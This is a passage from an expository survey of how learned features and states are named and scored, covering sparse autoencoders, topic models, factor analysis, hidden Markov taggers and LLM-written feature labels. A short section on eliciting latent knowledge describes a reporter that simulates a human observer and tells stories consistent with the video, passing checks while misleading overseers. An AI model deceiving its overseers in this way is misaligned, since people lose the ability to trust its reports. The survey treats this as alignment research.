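There are other reasons to read these results cautiously. Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the Serbian version counts as a miss. The model may also have represented the content with a more general feature. And the results barely changed when Karne dropped the requirement that the name describe content, which suggests that the features are uneven and that a better labeller would have written much the same names from the same examples.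 An auditor who reads "Olympic athletes" still can't tell that the feature is less reliable in Serbian Cyrillic. "Olympic athletes, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic" would be clumsier but closer to the truth.

Karne thinks training data is the likely cause, since English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in one large collection, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%. The order of the miss rates fits this, but the experiment can't establish it.

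### Preferring simple names

One reply to Goodman is to choose the simplest name that fits. This attacks the premise that many names fit the examples, by refusing to consider most of them. It works surprisingly well as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose there are $N$ possible names, and a labeller tests them on $m$ passages drawn at random. A name that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all passages gets every test right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such bad name survives is therefore at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and it falls below $\delta$ once

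$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about $10^{40}$ names of ten words. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, about 1,900 passages are enough. For a rare state, half of them should be passages where the state is active, since otherwise the name "never active" would pass. The labeller can then be 95% confident that any ten-word name that fits all 1,900 is right on at least 95% of passages from the same mixture.

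The guarantee does not cover a different mixture. Two thousand English passages would not have ruled out "Olympic athletes", and that short name would have been chosen over the longer, more accurate one. The sparsity penalty can also work against simple names, as when the feature for words that start with S did not activate on the word "short".

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar preference for simple reporters. A penalty on complexity ought to favour the direct translator, because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's nodes to human concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, but the dictionary may keep growing as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, even "how many people are in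 the room?" could take a very long definition, and past some point the simulator is simpler.

They are more hopeful about penalising computation, since the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they have no training set that guarantees it an advantage. Another proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers vary more. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the video.

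### Natural abstractions

Simplicity would be a better guide if people and models had good reason to end up with the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that they do. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description. Working out a sled's speed, for example, takes a few quantities, not the position of every atom. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and many kinds of mind and machine will learn roughly the same ones.

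The natural abstraction hypothesis also challenges the premise that many names fit, but it relies on a claim about the world rather than a preference for brevity. According to a reply, apparently by Wentworth, in the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, natural abstractions are roughly discrete. No second one lies arbitrarily close to the first, so approximate pointing is enough to pick out a single concept. The reply cites as evidence that people easily learn one another's words. If there were as many candidate meanings as Goodman's construction allows, people would need far too many examples to learn a word.

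Commenters in the same discussion doubted that human concepts are so uniform. One thought the hypothesis was more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which may depend on accidents of human evolution. Another described Polynesian navigators who track the position of a third island while sailing between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, but that is hard to reconcile with the island sometimes being imaginary. Their difficulty closely resembles that of Quine's linguist, even though the anthropologists and navigators had the same kind of brain and could talk to each other.

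*The natural abstraction hypothesis*, an overview of the idea, says that how far AI concepts converge on human ones will probably depend heavily on how well the AI's data and knowledge match ours. Karne's results fit that picture. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases shared 39% of the features active on either one, against 13% for unrelated sentences, so the model seems to have something like common concepts across languages. But the features were less reliable in rarer languages. The sparse autoencoder may be splitting or blurring concepts that the model itself represents cleanly, but auditors who read feature names still have to work with its features.

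Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a set of examples may not settle a name. In the vault case, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" could both be natural abstractions, and quite distinct ones. If the candidates form a discrete set, a few examples can settle the name if they include one on which the candidates differ. Training on cases that people can check leaves those examples out.

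### Choosing better tests

A labeller can look for *near misses*, inputs that differ from an activating example in one respect, so that one rival name fits them and another does not. In Quine's example, a boy who has studied some American five-cent coins might treat "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" as names for the same thing, because every such coin has an Indian on one side and a buffalo on the other. No genuine coin would separate the names, but a forger could make one with the Indian and no buffalo. Karne's change of alphabet works in the same way, since it changes only the letters of the sentence.

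Near misses change the examples so that the candidate names no longer agree on them, and they are very good at eliminating a particular rival name. They can't eliminate a rival that nobody has thought of. Somebody had to suspect that the alphabet might matter before testing Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin.

The assumption that a labeller works from a given set of examples looks weaker if the labeller is an AI agent that can run the model, write its own test inputs and revise the name after each result. If two names disagree on one passage in 100,000, random sampling needs about 100,000 passages on average to find a disagreement, but an agent comparing the two names can write such a passage immediately. Ideally, each test would rule out half of the remaining names, and 133 tests would be enough to choose among all $10^{40}$ ten-word names. Ma and colleagues took a step in this direction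 by searching for counterexamples to "reasoning". A few such inputs are enough to refute a name, but a name that survives has passed only the tests the agent thought of. An agent that wrote its tests in English would have missed the problem with Serbian.

Better tests also require somebody to know what the test input is. Anyone can run the network to see whether a state is active, and it is easy to confirm that a sentence is in Serbian. For a name like "deception", though, the labeller needs inputs that really are deceptive, including ones that would fool the labeller. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities and the operator exploits the ninth, which the observers never consider. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would now give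 wrong answers in training. A reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would still pass, but it would fail on an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

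## Names given by people and by matching against labelled data

The oldest way to name a learned state is to look at the items it responds to and write down what they seem to have in common. Psychologists named the results of *factor analysis* this way long before language models existed. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements, such as scores on school tests, by a few unobserved quantities called factors. It produces a table of *loadings*, which show how strongly each measurement is associated with each factor, and the researcher names each factor after the measurements with the largest loadings on it.

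### The naming fallacy

Methodologists warn against the *naming fallacy*, the assumption that researchers understand a factor, or have even identified it correctly, because they have given it a name. This illustrative table, with invented numbers, shows two ways to describe the same four tests:

| Test | "Verbal ability" | "Mathematical ability" | "General ability" | "Words over numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
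| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| Algebra | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.707 | −0.283 |
| Geometry | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.707 | −0.283 |

To predict the correlation between two tests, the model multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds up the products. With the first pair of factors, vocabulary and reading should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and vocabulary and algebra at 0.42. The second pair gives exactly the same predictions. This follows from the model's formula for the correlations, $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$, where $\Lambda$ holds the loadings and $\Psi$ the variation peculiar to each test. Replacing $\Lambda$ by $\Lambda Q$ changes nothing if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, because then $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity. Renumbering the states in the weather model left the states themselves unchanged, but this change produces different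 factors with different names, and we can't use test data to choose between them, however much we have.

Even after an analyst settles on one pair of factors, a factor's name can go beyond the evidence. A factor with high loadings on vocabulary and reading could reflect verbal ability, years of schooling, or how well people know the language of the tests. All three would produce the same loadings, but readers will expect different things from a factor called "verbal ability" than from one called "years of schooling". The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder rules out most rotations, since a rotated code usually has more active features, but it doesn't help with this problem.

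### Topics and the odd word out

People who name topics usually work from a list of each topic's most probable words, and real lists are messier than "loan, rate, deposit, branch". In *Topic Modelling*, Williams, Arman and colleagues (2024) divided 149 short written replies, collected by a software company, into ten topics. One list included shortened forms of "blood", "donate", "service" and "clinic", and they suggest naming it "blood donation service", although it also included "tree" and "milk". Another list included "piano", "kitchen", "bond" and "stress", and they describe it as ambiguous without context. A reader who sees only a tidy name can't tell these cases apart, and wouldn't know that "tree" and "milk" were on the first list.

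Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people can see a theme in a topic. They took the topic's five most probable words and added an *intruder*, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. They then shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the five real words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and about one guess in six will be right. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

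Chang and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, fitted to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each job had ten tasks and was done by eight workers, who were each paid between 7 and 15 cents. The researchers also measured statistical fit in the usual way. They set aside a fifth of the articles and had each model rank the whole vocabulary by how likely each word was to appear in a given article. A model that fits well ranks the words that do appear near the top.

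The *correlated topic model*, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, had the best average rank in five of the six comparisons. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the words that appeared had an average rank of 852, against 930 for *latent Dirichlet allocation*, the standard topic model, and 945 for the third, older model. But people found the intruder least often in the correlated model's topics, and in most cases they found it most often in those of latent Dirichlet allocation. Models that fitted better tended to have topics that were harder for people to understand. Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the collection into more and finer topics may make a model less useful to people even as its predictions improve.

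The correlated model's poor results may be partly due to the test. The intruder is a probable word from another topic, and if the two topics often occur together, it may fit in rather well. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the other two kinds of model. The oldest model's topics also became harder to read as their number increased.

A low score can also mean that readers agree with one another but differ from the model. One topic's words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. These judges would presumably have accepted "politics" as the topic's name, but that name would not have fit "taxis", one of the topic's most probable words.

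A perfect score doesn't show which name is right either. "Animals", "mammals" and "animals people keep" all exclude the apple, but "mammals" also excludes a parrot and "animals people keep" excludes a whale. The test measures whether people can see some name for a topic from its top five words. Chang and colleagues designed a companion test of how the model uses its topics. People see the title and opening sentences of an article along with four topics, three of which are the most prominent in the article according to the model, and pick the topic that doesn't belong. This is closer to what an auditor needs, since the auditor will use the name to understand particular documents.

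### Naming what a mouse is doing

Neuroscientists name states by watching video. MoSeq (motion sequencing) divides a mouse's movements into short recurring units called *syllables*, which are the states of a hidden Markov model. *Behavioral signature of trihexyphenidyl in the TOR1A (DYT1) knockin mouse model of dystonia* uses MoSeq in a drug experiment. A depth camera films the mouse from above, and software rotates every frame so that the mouse faces right, then reduces each frame to ten numbers. These numbers go into an *autoregressive* hidden Markov model, in which each state predicts the next frame from the frames before it, so a state corresponds to a way of moving rather than a posture.

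*Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior* describes typical syllables as a specific kind of rear, a bob of the head to the left, or a distinct way of pausing. They last about 300 milliseconds on average. The fitting procedure doesn't fix the number of syllables in advance, but keeps revising how many there are, what they look like and which follow which. Each syllable allows some variation, so two instances of the same one may look slightly different.

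A researcher can name a syllable by watching many instances of it side by side. The videos published with *Behavioral and brain-wide neural signatures of sundowning in Alzheimer's disease* show instances in a grid, and a white dot on each mouse marks where the syllable begins and ends. According to the captions, syllables 13 and 14 "qualitatively" resemble right and left head turns, and syllable 10 resembles the mouse pulling its head back. Syllable 15 resembles a mouse entering the dark arms of an elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two sheltered arms and two open ones.

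A chart that labels its axis "right head turn" drops the caution in the word "resembles". Like any set of activating examples, a grid of examples of one syllable can test only the name's recall, so it doesn't show how many right head turns the model assigned to other syllables. Readers also can't tell from the name "entering the dark arms" what the syllable would look like in a box without arms. As a check, several people could name the same grid separately and compare their answers.

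Good names for individual syllables may not combine into a name for what the animal is doing. *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* used the distance between two mice to define approaching and leaving. Individual sequences of three syllables didn't correspond to these behaviours, although the broader pattern of syllables did reflect whether the mice were in contact. A person watching the video sees one mouse approach another, but each syllable covers only part of that action, and the model's sequences divide it differently.

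### Two ways to match states to a list

Matching names states using examples that people have already labelled, rather than a person's judgement of each state. A program gives each state the label that best agrees with when the state is active. Programs can do this matching in more than one way, and the choice can change which model looks better.

Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, tested whether a hidden Markov model could discover parts of speech from text alone. He fitted models to articles from the *Wall Street Journal* in which people had tagged every word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on. The models didn't receive the tags, and he used them only afterwards to find out what the states corresponded to. He scored each model in two ways:

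- *Many-to-one:* each state gets the tag that most often goes with it, and several states may share a tag.
- *One-to-one:* each tag can go to at most one state. A program assigns the pairs greedily until it runs out of states or tags.

The score in either case is the share of words for which the state's name matches the human tag. Johnson compared *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which looks for the parameters that make the text most probable, with *variational Bayes*, which he set up to favour states of unequal size. These are some of his averages over ten runs:

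| Model | Many-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| EM, 50 states | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Variational Bayes, 50 states | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| EM, 25 states | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| EM, 10 states | 0.43 | 0.41 |

EM with 50 states beats the other methods by a wide margin under many-to-one matching but loses under one-to-one matching. Johnson attributes this to EM giving each state a roughly equal number of words, while English words are spread unevenly over the parts of speech. Six tags cover more than 55% of the words in the collection. EM therefore seems to use several states for each common tag, which doesn't lower its many-to-one score but greatly lowers its one-to-one score.

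A small illustrative example shows how this works. Two models with three states each have sorted the same 100 words, of which 60 are nouns, 30 are verbs and 10 are determiners:

| | A: nouns | A: verbs | A: determiners | B: nouns | B: verbs | B: determiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| State 2 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 18 | 1 |
| State 3 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

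Many-to-one matching names the states of model A "noun", "noun" and "verb", which is right for 28 + 27 + 25 = 80 words. It names model B's states "noun", "verb" and "determiner", which is right for 45 + 18 + 8 = 71 words, so A looks better. One-to-one matching doesn't change B's names or score. But it names A's state 1 "noun" and state 3 "verb", which leaves only "determiner" for state 2, and A's score drops to 53. State 2's name is now wrong for every word in it, even though 90% of its words are nouns.

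Many-to-one accuracy is the average recall of the names, weighted by how often each state is active, and does not measure precision. The name "noun" for state 1 of model A has a recall of 28/30 = 0.93 but a precision of 28/60 = 0.47, because more than half of the nouns are in other states. Johnson cites the extreme case of a model with unlimited states, which scores 100% by giving every word in the text its own state. Assigning the names on one part of the text and scoring them on another would catch this, because the states from the first part would not occur in the second.

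Many-to-one matching gives roughly the right score for an auditor who looks up the states active in one case and reads their names, but it can badly mislead an auditor who searches for a state by name. In model A, a search for "determiner" returns nothing, although all ten determiners are in a state called "verb". Under one-to-one matching, the same search returns a state that is never active on a determiner. Keeping the full table of counts would prevent both errors, because a matched name summarizes only one row of it.

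### Protein features and a curated database

Matching is especially attractive in biology, where few people can see what two stretches of protein have in common, but databases contain decades of expert annotation. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. They checked the names of 17 features against SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, and against the local structures that Boltz-1 itself predicted.

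A language model wrote the names, such as "zinc coordination (His/Cys ligands)". Jedryszek and Crook split each name into a claim about the type of amino acid and a claim about its surroundings, and decided by hand which annotation would confirm each claim before they calculated anything. Every claim about the amino acid held up. All but one of the names also made a claim about surroundings, and 11 of those 16 claims held up. Two of the five that failed had only four and seven active residues in the claimed surroundings, so those failures may reflect a lack of data rather than errors.

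They measured agreement by *enrichment*, which compares how common the named surroundings are where the feature is active with how common they are in a background set of residues. The result depends heavily on the background. One feature, named "isolated cysteine", had an enrichment of 68.5 against all residues, but mostly because it is active on cysteines. Against cysteines alone, its enrichment was 1.28. The cysteine was isolated in 86% of the cases where the feature was active, but about 67% of all cysteines in the data are isolated (0.86/1.28). Another feature, "proline at structural boundaries", was active on 86.5% of all prolines, and those were slightly less likely than other prolines to be at a boundary, so "proline" would have been a better name.

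Enrichment shows that a name contains real information about a feature, but not that a reader could use the name to predict when the feature will be active. The most impressive result was for a feature named after a histidine in the His-Arg-Asp motif, a short sequence in the working part of certain enzymes. The motif was 114 times as common where the feature was active as among histidines in general. But the feature was active on only nine of the 23 motifs in the data, so the name's precision was 0.39. Its recall was 53%, the share of the places where the feature was active that were in the motif. Both figures depend on the cutoff, since Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as active only above 60% of its maximum.

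All 17 features had passed a version of the odd-one-out test in which a language model was the judge. Across 5,640 trials, the model found the intruder 34.3% of the time, against 20% by chance. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids scored 36.3%. There is therefore little evidence that the model used the surrounding context, which is presumably why the claims about amino acids did much better than the claims about context.

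The language model that wrote the names had also seen nearby SwissProt annotations, so the database wasn't an entirely independent check. Jedryszek and Crook repeated the analysis without the proteins the model had seen, and no verdict changed.

They also matched in the other direction, searching each of 21 layers for the best feature for each of 35 concepts. The average F1 score was 0.84 for types of amino acid, which anyone can read directly off the input, and 0.67 for local structures such as helices. It was only 0.21 for SwissProt's annotations of function, which a biologist would most like to learn.

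### Bird pictures and larger dictionaries

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, to labels people had given to photographs. One set of labels covers 312 attributes of birds, such as leg colour, and the other covers 80 kinds of everyday object. For each concept, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the labels. They also tried groups of up to three features, counting a group as active when any member was. Groups consistently matched the labels better, as one would expect if a concept is often split over several features.

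They tested the matches with pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. An image generator gave a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one, or removed an umbrella from a street, and changed as little else as possible. Near misses like these can help distinguish between rival names. If a group of features is correctly matched to spotted breasts, it should become active when the spots appear. The score is the average change for attributes that the edit added minus the average change for those it removed.

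Klotz and colleagues varied the number of features from 128 to 4,096. For one common type of autoencoder, the matches on bird pictures improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four types scored worse on the edited pictures at larger sizes, though one of them did so only at the largest size. The fourth type didn't decline, and on birds another type stayed level. So adding features can make the matches look better while the features respond less reliably to what they are supposed to match. It is unclear how far this pattern extends, because the edits are imperfect (the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs not checked by hand are faulty) and 4,096 features is very few by the standards of language models.

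### Good matches by luck

Matches improve with the number of features partly by chance. Suppose people have marked a concept on 10 of 100 pictures, and an unrelated feature is active on 10 pictures at random. The two sets share one picture on average, which gives an F1 score of 0.1. But a program that matches states to names reports only the best candidate. Among 128 such unrelated features, the best reaches 0.4 about 65% of the time. Among 4,096, the best reaches 0.5 about 94% of the time, and among 131,000, the size of the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, it reaches 0.6 about 98% of the time.

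Chance matches score much lower when there are more labelled examples. With 1,000 pictures and the same proportions, the best of 131,000 useless features would score only about 0.25. The danger is therefore greatest for rare concepts, which have few labelled examples. Choosing the match on some pictures and scoring it on others also helps, because a feature that matched by chance falls back to 0.1 on average on the new pictures.

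Klotz and colleagues correct for chance matches by matching an untrained autoencoder in the same way and subtracting its score, which also rises with dictionary size. This corrects the average but doesn't show which individual names are accidental. An untrained baseline can also score high. Jedryszek and Crook mention earlier work on a different protein model, in which researchers shuffled the model's weights and sparse autoencoders still produced hundreds of features that met a published criterion for detecting an amino acid.

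The other limit is that matching can only find concepts that somebody has labelled. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this, and they suspect that some of their unmatched features represent backgrounds or low-level properties of the image. Several of the protein names mentioned features of the surroundings, most often a cell membrane, for which Jedryszek and Crook had no annotation, so they recorded those parts of the names as unscored. This is better than forcing a match, as the state called "determiner" shows, but it leaves those parts untested. The limit is severe for an audit, because somebody must already have thought of the dangerous concept and collected labelled examples of it.

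### From Wikipedia titles to written phrases

Researchers have tried choosing topic names from a very long list instead of a short one. *Automatic Labelling of Topics with Neural Embeddings* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2016) describes a 2011 method by Lau and others that uses the titles of Wikipedia articles as possible names. The method sends a topic's ten most probable words to two search engines, pools the top eight titles from each, adds shorter phrases taken from those titles, and ranks the results by how strongly they are associated with the topic's words.

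Bhatia and colleagues replaced the search engines with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place words and titles with similar uses close together. They ranked every title by its average closeness to the ten words. The kind of embedding affected how broad the names were. For a topic that included "vmware", "server", "virtual" and "oracle", one kind produced "software" and "operating system", which are too broad, and the other produced "microsoft exchange server" and "windows server 2008", which are too narrow. They combined the two kinds.

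They then paid people to rate each candidate from 0 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (very good). The method's first choice averaged about 2.0 across blogs, books and news. For the blog and book topics, always choosing the highest-rated candidate would have averaged about 2.5. So about half of the shortfall from 3 came from not picking the best candidate, and half from candidate lists that didn't include a very good name.

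Even a long list of candidate names can lack the right one, so *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels* (Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson, 2020) trained a neural network to write names instead. The training data were about 226,000 pairs of Wikipedia titles and words from the corresponding articles. The network could write names that no list would contain, but some were useless. It gave the name "and" to a topic about arteries, stents and aneurysms, and the name "the" to a topic with the words "mr", "mrs", "young" and "lady". For a topic with the words "plane", "kennedy", "flight", "pilot" and "search", one version wrote "the vanishing of flight". That name sounds odd, but it mentions a disappearance, which the best-rated titles, "airplane", "boeing 737" and "airliner", leave out.

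Alokaili and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, to compare their names with names that people had rated highly. Their best version scored 0.929, against 0.902 for using the topic's top two words. It isn't clear how much that difference means. *TopicTag* (Wanna, Solovyev and colleagues, 2024) compared BERTScore with human ratings of names that language models had written for topics in scientific abstracts. In four groups of raters, BERTScore accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in the ratings.

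The human raters didn't agree especially well either. Wanna and colleagues had seven raters, all authors of the paper, score the names from 1 to 5, and measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.46. Some errors were obvious, such as "Construction Project Management" for a topic that an expert had named "Knowledge Base Construction". But the labellers' average ratings ranged from 3.19 to 3.78, and when raters agree this loosely, that gap is weak evidence that the highest-rated labeller writes better names than the lowest-rated one.

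## Names written by language models, and how they are scored

Matching needs a ready-made list of names, and a large dictionary has too many features for people to read examples of each one. So researchers use language models. One model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a name for it. Then a model, often the same one, tries to predict from the name when the feature is active.

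*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Steven Bills and others, 2023) made this approach popular. As Paulo and colleagues summarise it, GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron of GPT-2, a much smaller model, was active, and wrote a short description. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activity in a passage. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Researchers have since mostly moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders and have devised tests that need less compute, but they still use a labeller and a scorer.

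### From activations to a name

Several later projects have adopted the version that Paulo and colleagues published in 2025. It has four steps:

1. *Collect activations.* Run the model on 10 million tokens of text, in pieces of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. *Choose examples.* For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. The active token can be anywhere in the passage.
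3. *Write the name.* Show the 40 passages to the labeller, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (an open model from Meta), with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their strengths listed after each passage.
4. *Score the name.* Give a scorer the name and a fresh set of passages, and check how well it can tell which ones activate the feature.

For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The labeller's name for it described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

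The labeller reads at most 1,280 tokens per feature, about one in 7,800 of those collected. The prompt calls for a concise description and allows the labeller to leave out examples it judges uninformative. This keeps names short, but it also lets the labeller leave out examples that don't fit the description. Paulo and colleagues expect the procedure to do badly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context, and leave those for later work.

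The instructions also affect what kind of name the labeller returns. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) studies features that are active or inactive on a whole 128-token text. Its prompt tells the labeller to describe the topic, domain, style, intent or function of the text in at most 30 words, and not to look for a trigger token. A labeller told to look for trigger tokens will tend to find words, while one given this prompt will tend to find themes. If a feature responds to a word that is common in legal writing, the two could reasonably return "hereby" and "contracts".

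Giving the labeller more help has made surprisingly little difference. In July 2024, the research lab EleutherAI described an early version of the pipeline. The lab tried having the labeller reason in steps, showing it the strength of each activation, and listing the words that the feature makes more likely to come next. None of this raised the scores much, and the labellers often focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer names. The list of likely next words did help with some features. One was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation, and the labeller found no pattern until it saw that the feature promoted "her", "she" and "herself".

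A stronger labeller improves scores up to a point. Paulo and colleagues found that larger models wrote better-scoring names, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's names scored little higher than Llama 3.1 70B's, and both did about as well as names written by a person. They had tuned the prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with a prompt of its own. The human comparison in EleutherAI's earlier work was small, with one researcher naming 35 features and each model naming 350.

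### Strong examples and weak ones

The choice of the 40 examples affects the name considerably. Paulo and colleagues found that names based only on a feature's strongest activating passages are concise and specific, and that scorers using them are better at rejecting inactive passages. But recall falls steeply toward the weaker deciles (tenths of the activating passages, ranked by strength). Names based on passages from the whole range hold up better there, but some are too broad to be useful. The "buffer" feature, whose name gained *Buffy* from a wider sample, is an example of better coverage, and the feature whose name went from leftovers to words near prepositions is an example of a name that became too broad.

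This trade-off arises because the labeller sees only activating examples. An example that a name doesn't fit shows that the name is too narrow, but no activating example can show that a name is too broad. The strongest examples usually have a lot in common, so the labeller can find a specific description that fits them all, and it sees no evidence that the feature does anything else. A sample from all ten deciles includes weak activations, which according to EleutherAI tend to be less related to what the feature seems to stand for. To cover those as well, the labeller needs a more general description, and none of the examples can show that it is too general.

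One remedy is to show the labeller inactive passages as well. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeller that sees ten random activating phrases and ten random inactive ones. But random inactive text is usually about something else, so it rules out only very broad names. EleutherAI suggested taking the inactive passages from a feature's neighbours, meaning features with similar directions in the network. A neighbour of the "return" feature might be active on "went ahead" and "moved forward". Neighbouring features are sometimes active together, though, so some passages chosen as counterexamples would also activate the feature being named. EleutherAI treated its results as preliminary.

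On average, names from the wider sample score higher in the tests that Paulo and colleagues ran. The tests lean the same way, however, because they use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a feature that is active on one passage in 1,000 and compare two names:

| | Recall | Inactive passages wrongly picked out | Balanced score | Precision on ordinary text |
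|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow name | 60% | 2% | 79% | 2.9% |
| Broad name | 90% | 20% | 85% | 0.4% |

The broad name gets the higher balanced score, but the narrow name is over six times as precise on ordinary text. A researcher who chose the sampling method by balanced score would choose the one that produces broad names.

### Predicting when a feature is active

Five of the scores that Paulo and colleagues compare test the claim about inputs, each in its own way.

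Bills and others tested names by *simulation*. The scorer reads the name and a passage and predicts a strength $\hat a_t$ for every token $t$. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real strengths $a_t$. EleutherAI gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Suppose the test consists of ten 32-token passages in which the feature is active once, on "stop", and ten inactive passages that don't contain the word. A scorer with the broad name marks every "stop" and gets a correlation of 1. If each inactive passage had contained something like "bus stop", the correlation would have been about 0.70. The usual test set mixes the strongest examples with random text, which contains few other uses of "stop".

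In *detection*, the scorer judges only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. This is easier, so smaller models can do it and researchers can test more passages, including ones where the feature is only weakly active. The scorer can also be right about a passage without knowing which tokens activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that detection better fits the purpose of a name. A feature is inactive nearly all the time, so most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it is active at all. They therefore prefer a name that separates active from inactive passages to one that predicts exact strengths within the active ones.

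*Fuzzing* marks some tokens in each passage and asks the scorer whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's version, the scorer sees seven activating passages from each decile, five marked correctly and two with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. A name that identifies the right words but not their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, as "linking verbs" did for the feature that was active on "is". The two scores together are therefore more informative than either alone. A serious weakness of fuzzing is that EleutherAI's scorers recognised almost none of the wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were random. A scorer that accepts every marking gets 50 of the 70 passages right without reading the name. EleutherAI therefore gives the two kinds of passage equal weight, which reduces that scorer's result to 50%.

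*Surprisal* uses a language model's sense of how likely a text is. For a name $z$ and a passage $x$, the scorer computes

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z),$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed dummy name. If the real name is good, it should make active passages more predictable and do little for inactive ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one (the *AUROC*), so 0.5 is guessing.

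*Embedding* treats the name as a search query. A small model turns the name and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score is again the AUROC, computed here from how close each passage's list is to the name's. This is the fastest of the five tests, and using a much larger embedding model did not improve it significantly.

EleutherAI also reversed the test by having a model write ten sentences that fit the name and counting how many activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 names, none of the sentences did. This *generation* score can reveal that a name is too broad, which the other tests often miss. It can also miss part of a feature's behaviour. Given the name "the word *stop*", a model might write ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop" or "bus stop".

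### Predicting what a feature does

The sixth score concerns the output. To compute an *intervention* score, Paulo and colleagues have the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally (giving text $g$) and once with the feature altered (giving text $i$). A scorer then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the name $z$ as a description of the change. The score is the average gain:

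$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\,\big].$$

For example, if the name "words about reputation" has a log-probability of −18 after the altered text and −24 after the ordinary text, that prompt contributes 6.

A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word forever, and that effect is easy to name. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured as the average shift in the model's next-word probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The score does detect something, since at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B real features scored higher than features of a randomly initialised autoencoder, and real names scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

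Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. Each feature had two names, one written from its activating examples and scored by fuzzing, the other written from the effects of interventions and scored by intervention. The correlation therefore compares how easy a feature's inputs and its effects are to describe, and does not show that names which predict inputs badly predict effects well.

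### Do the scores agree with people?

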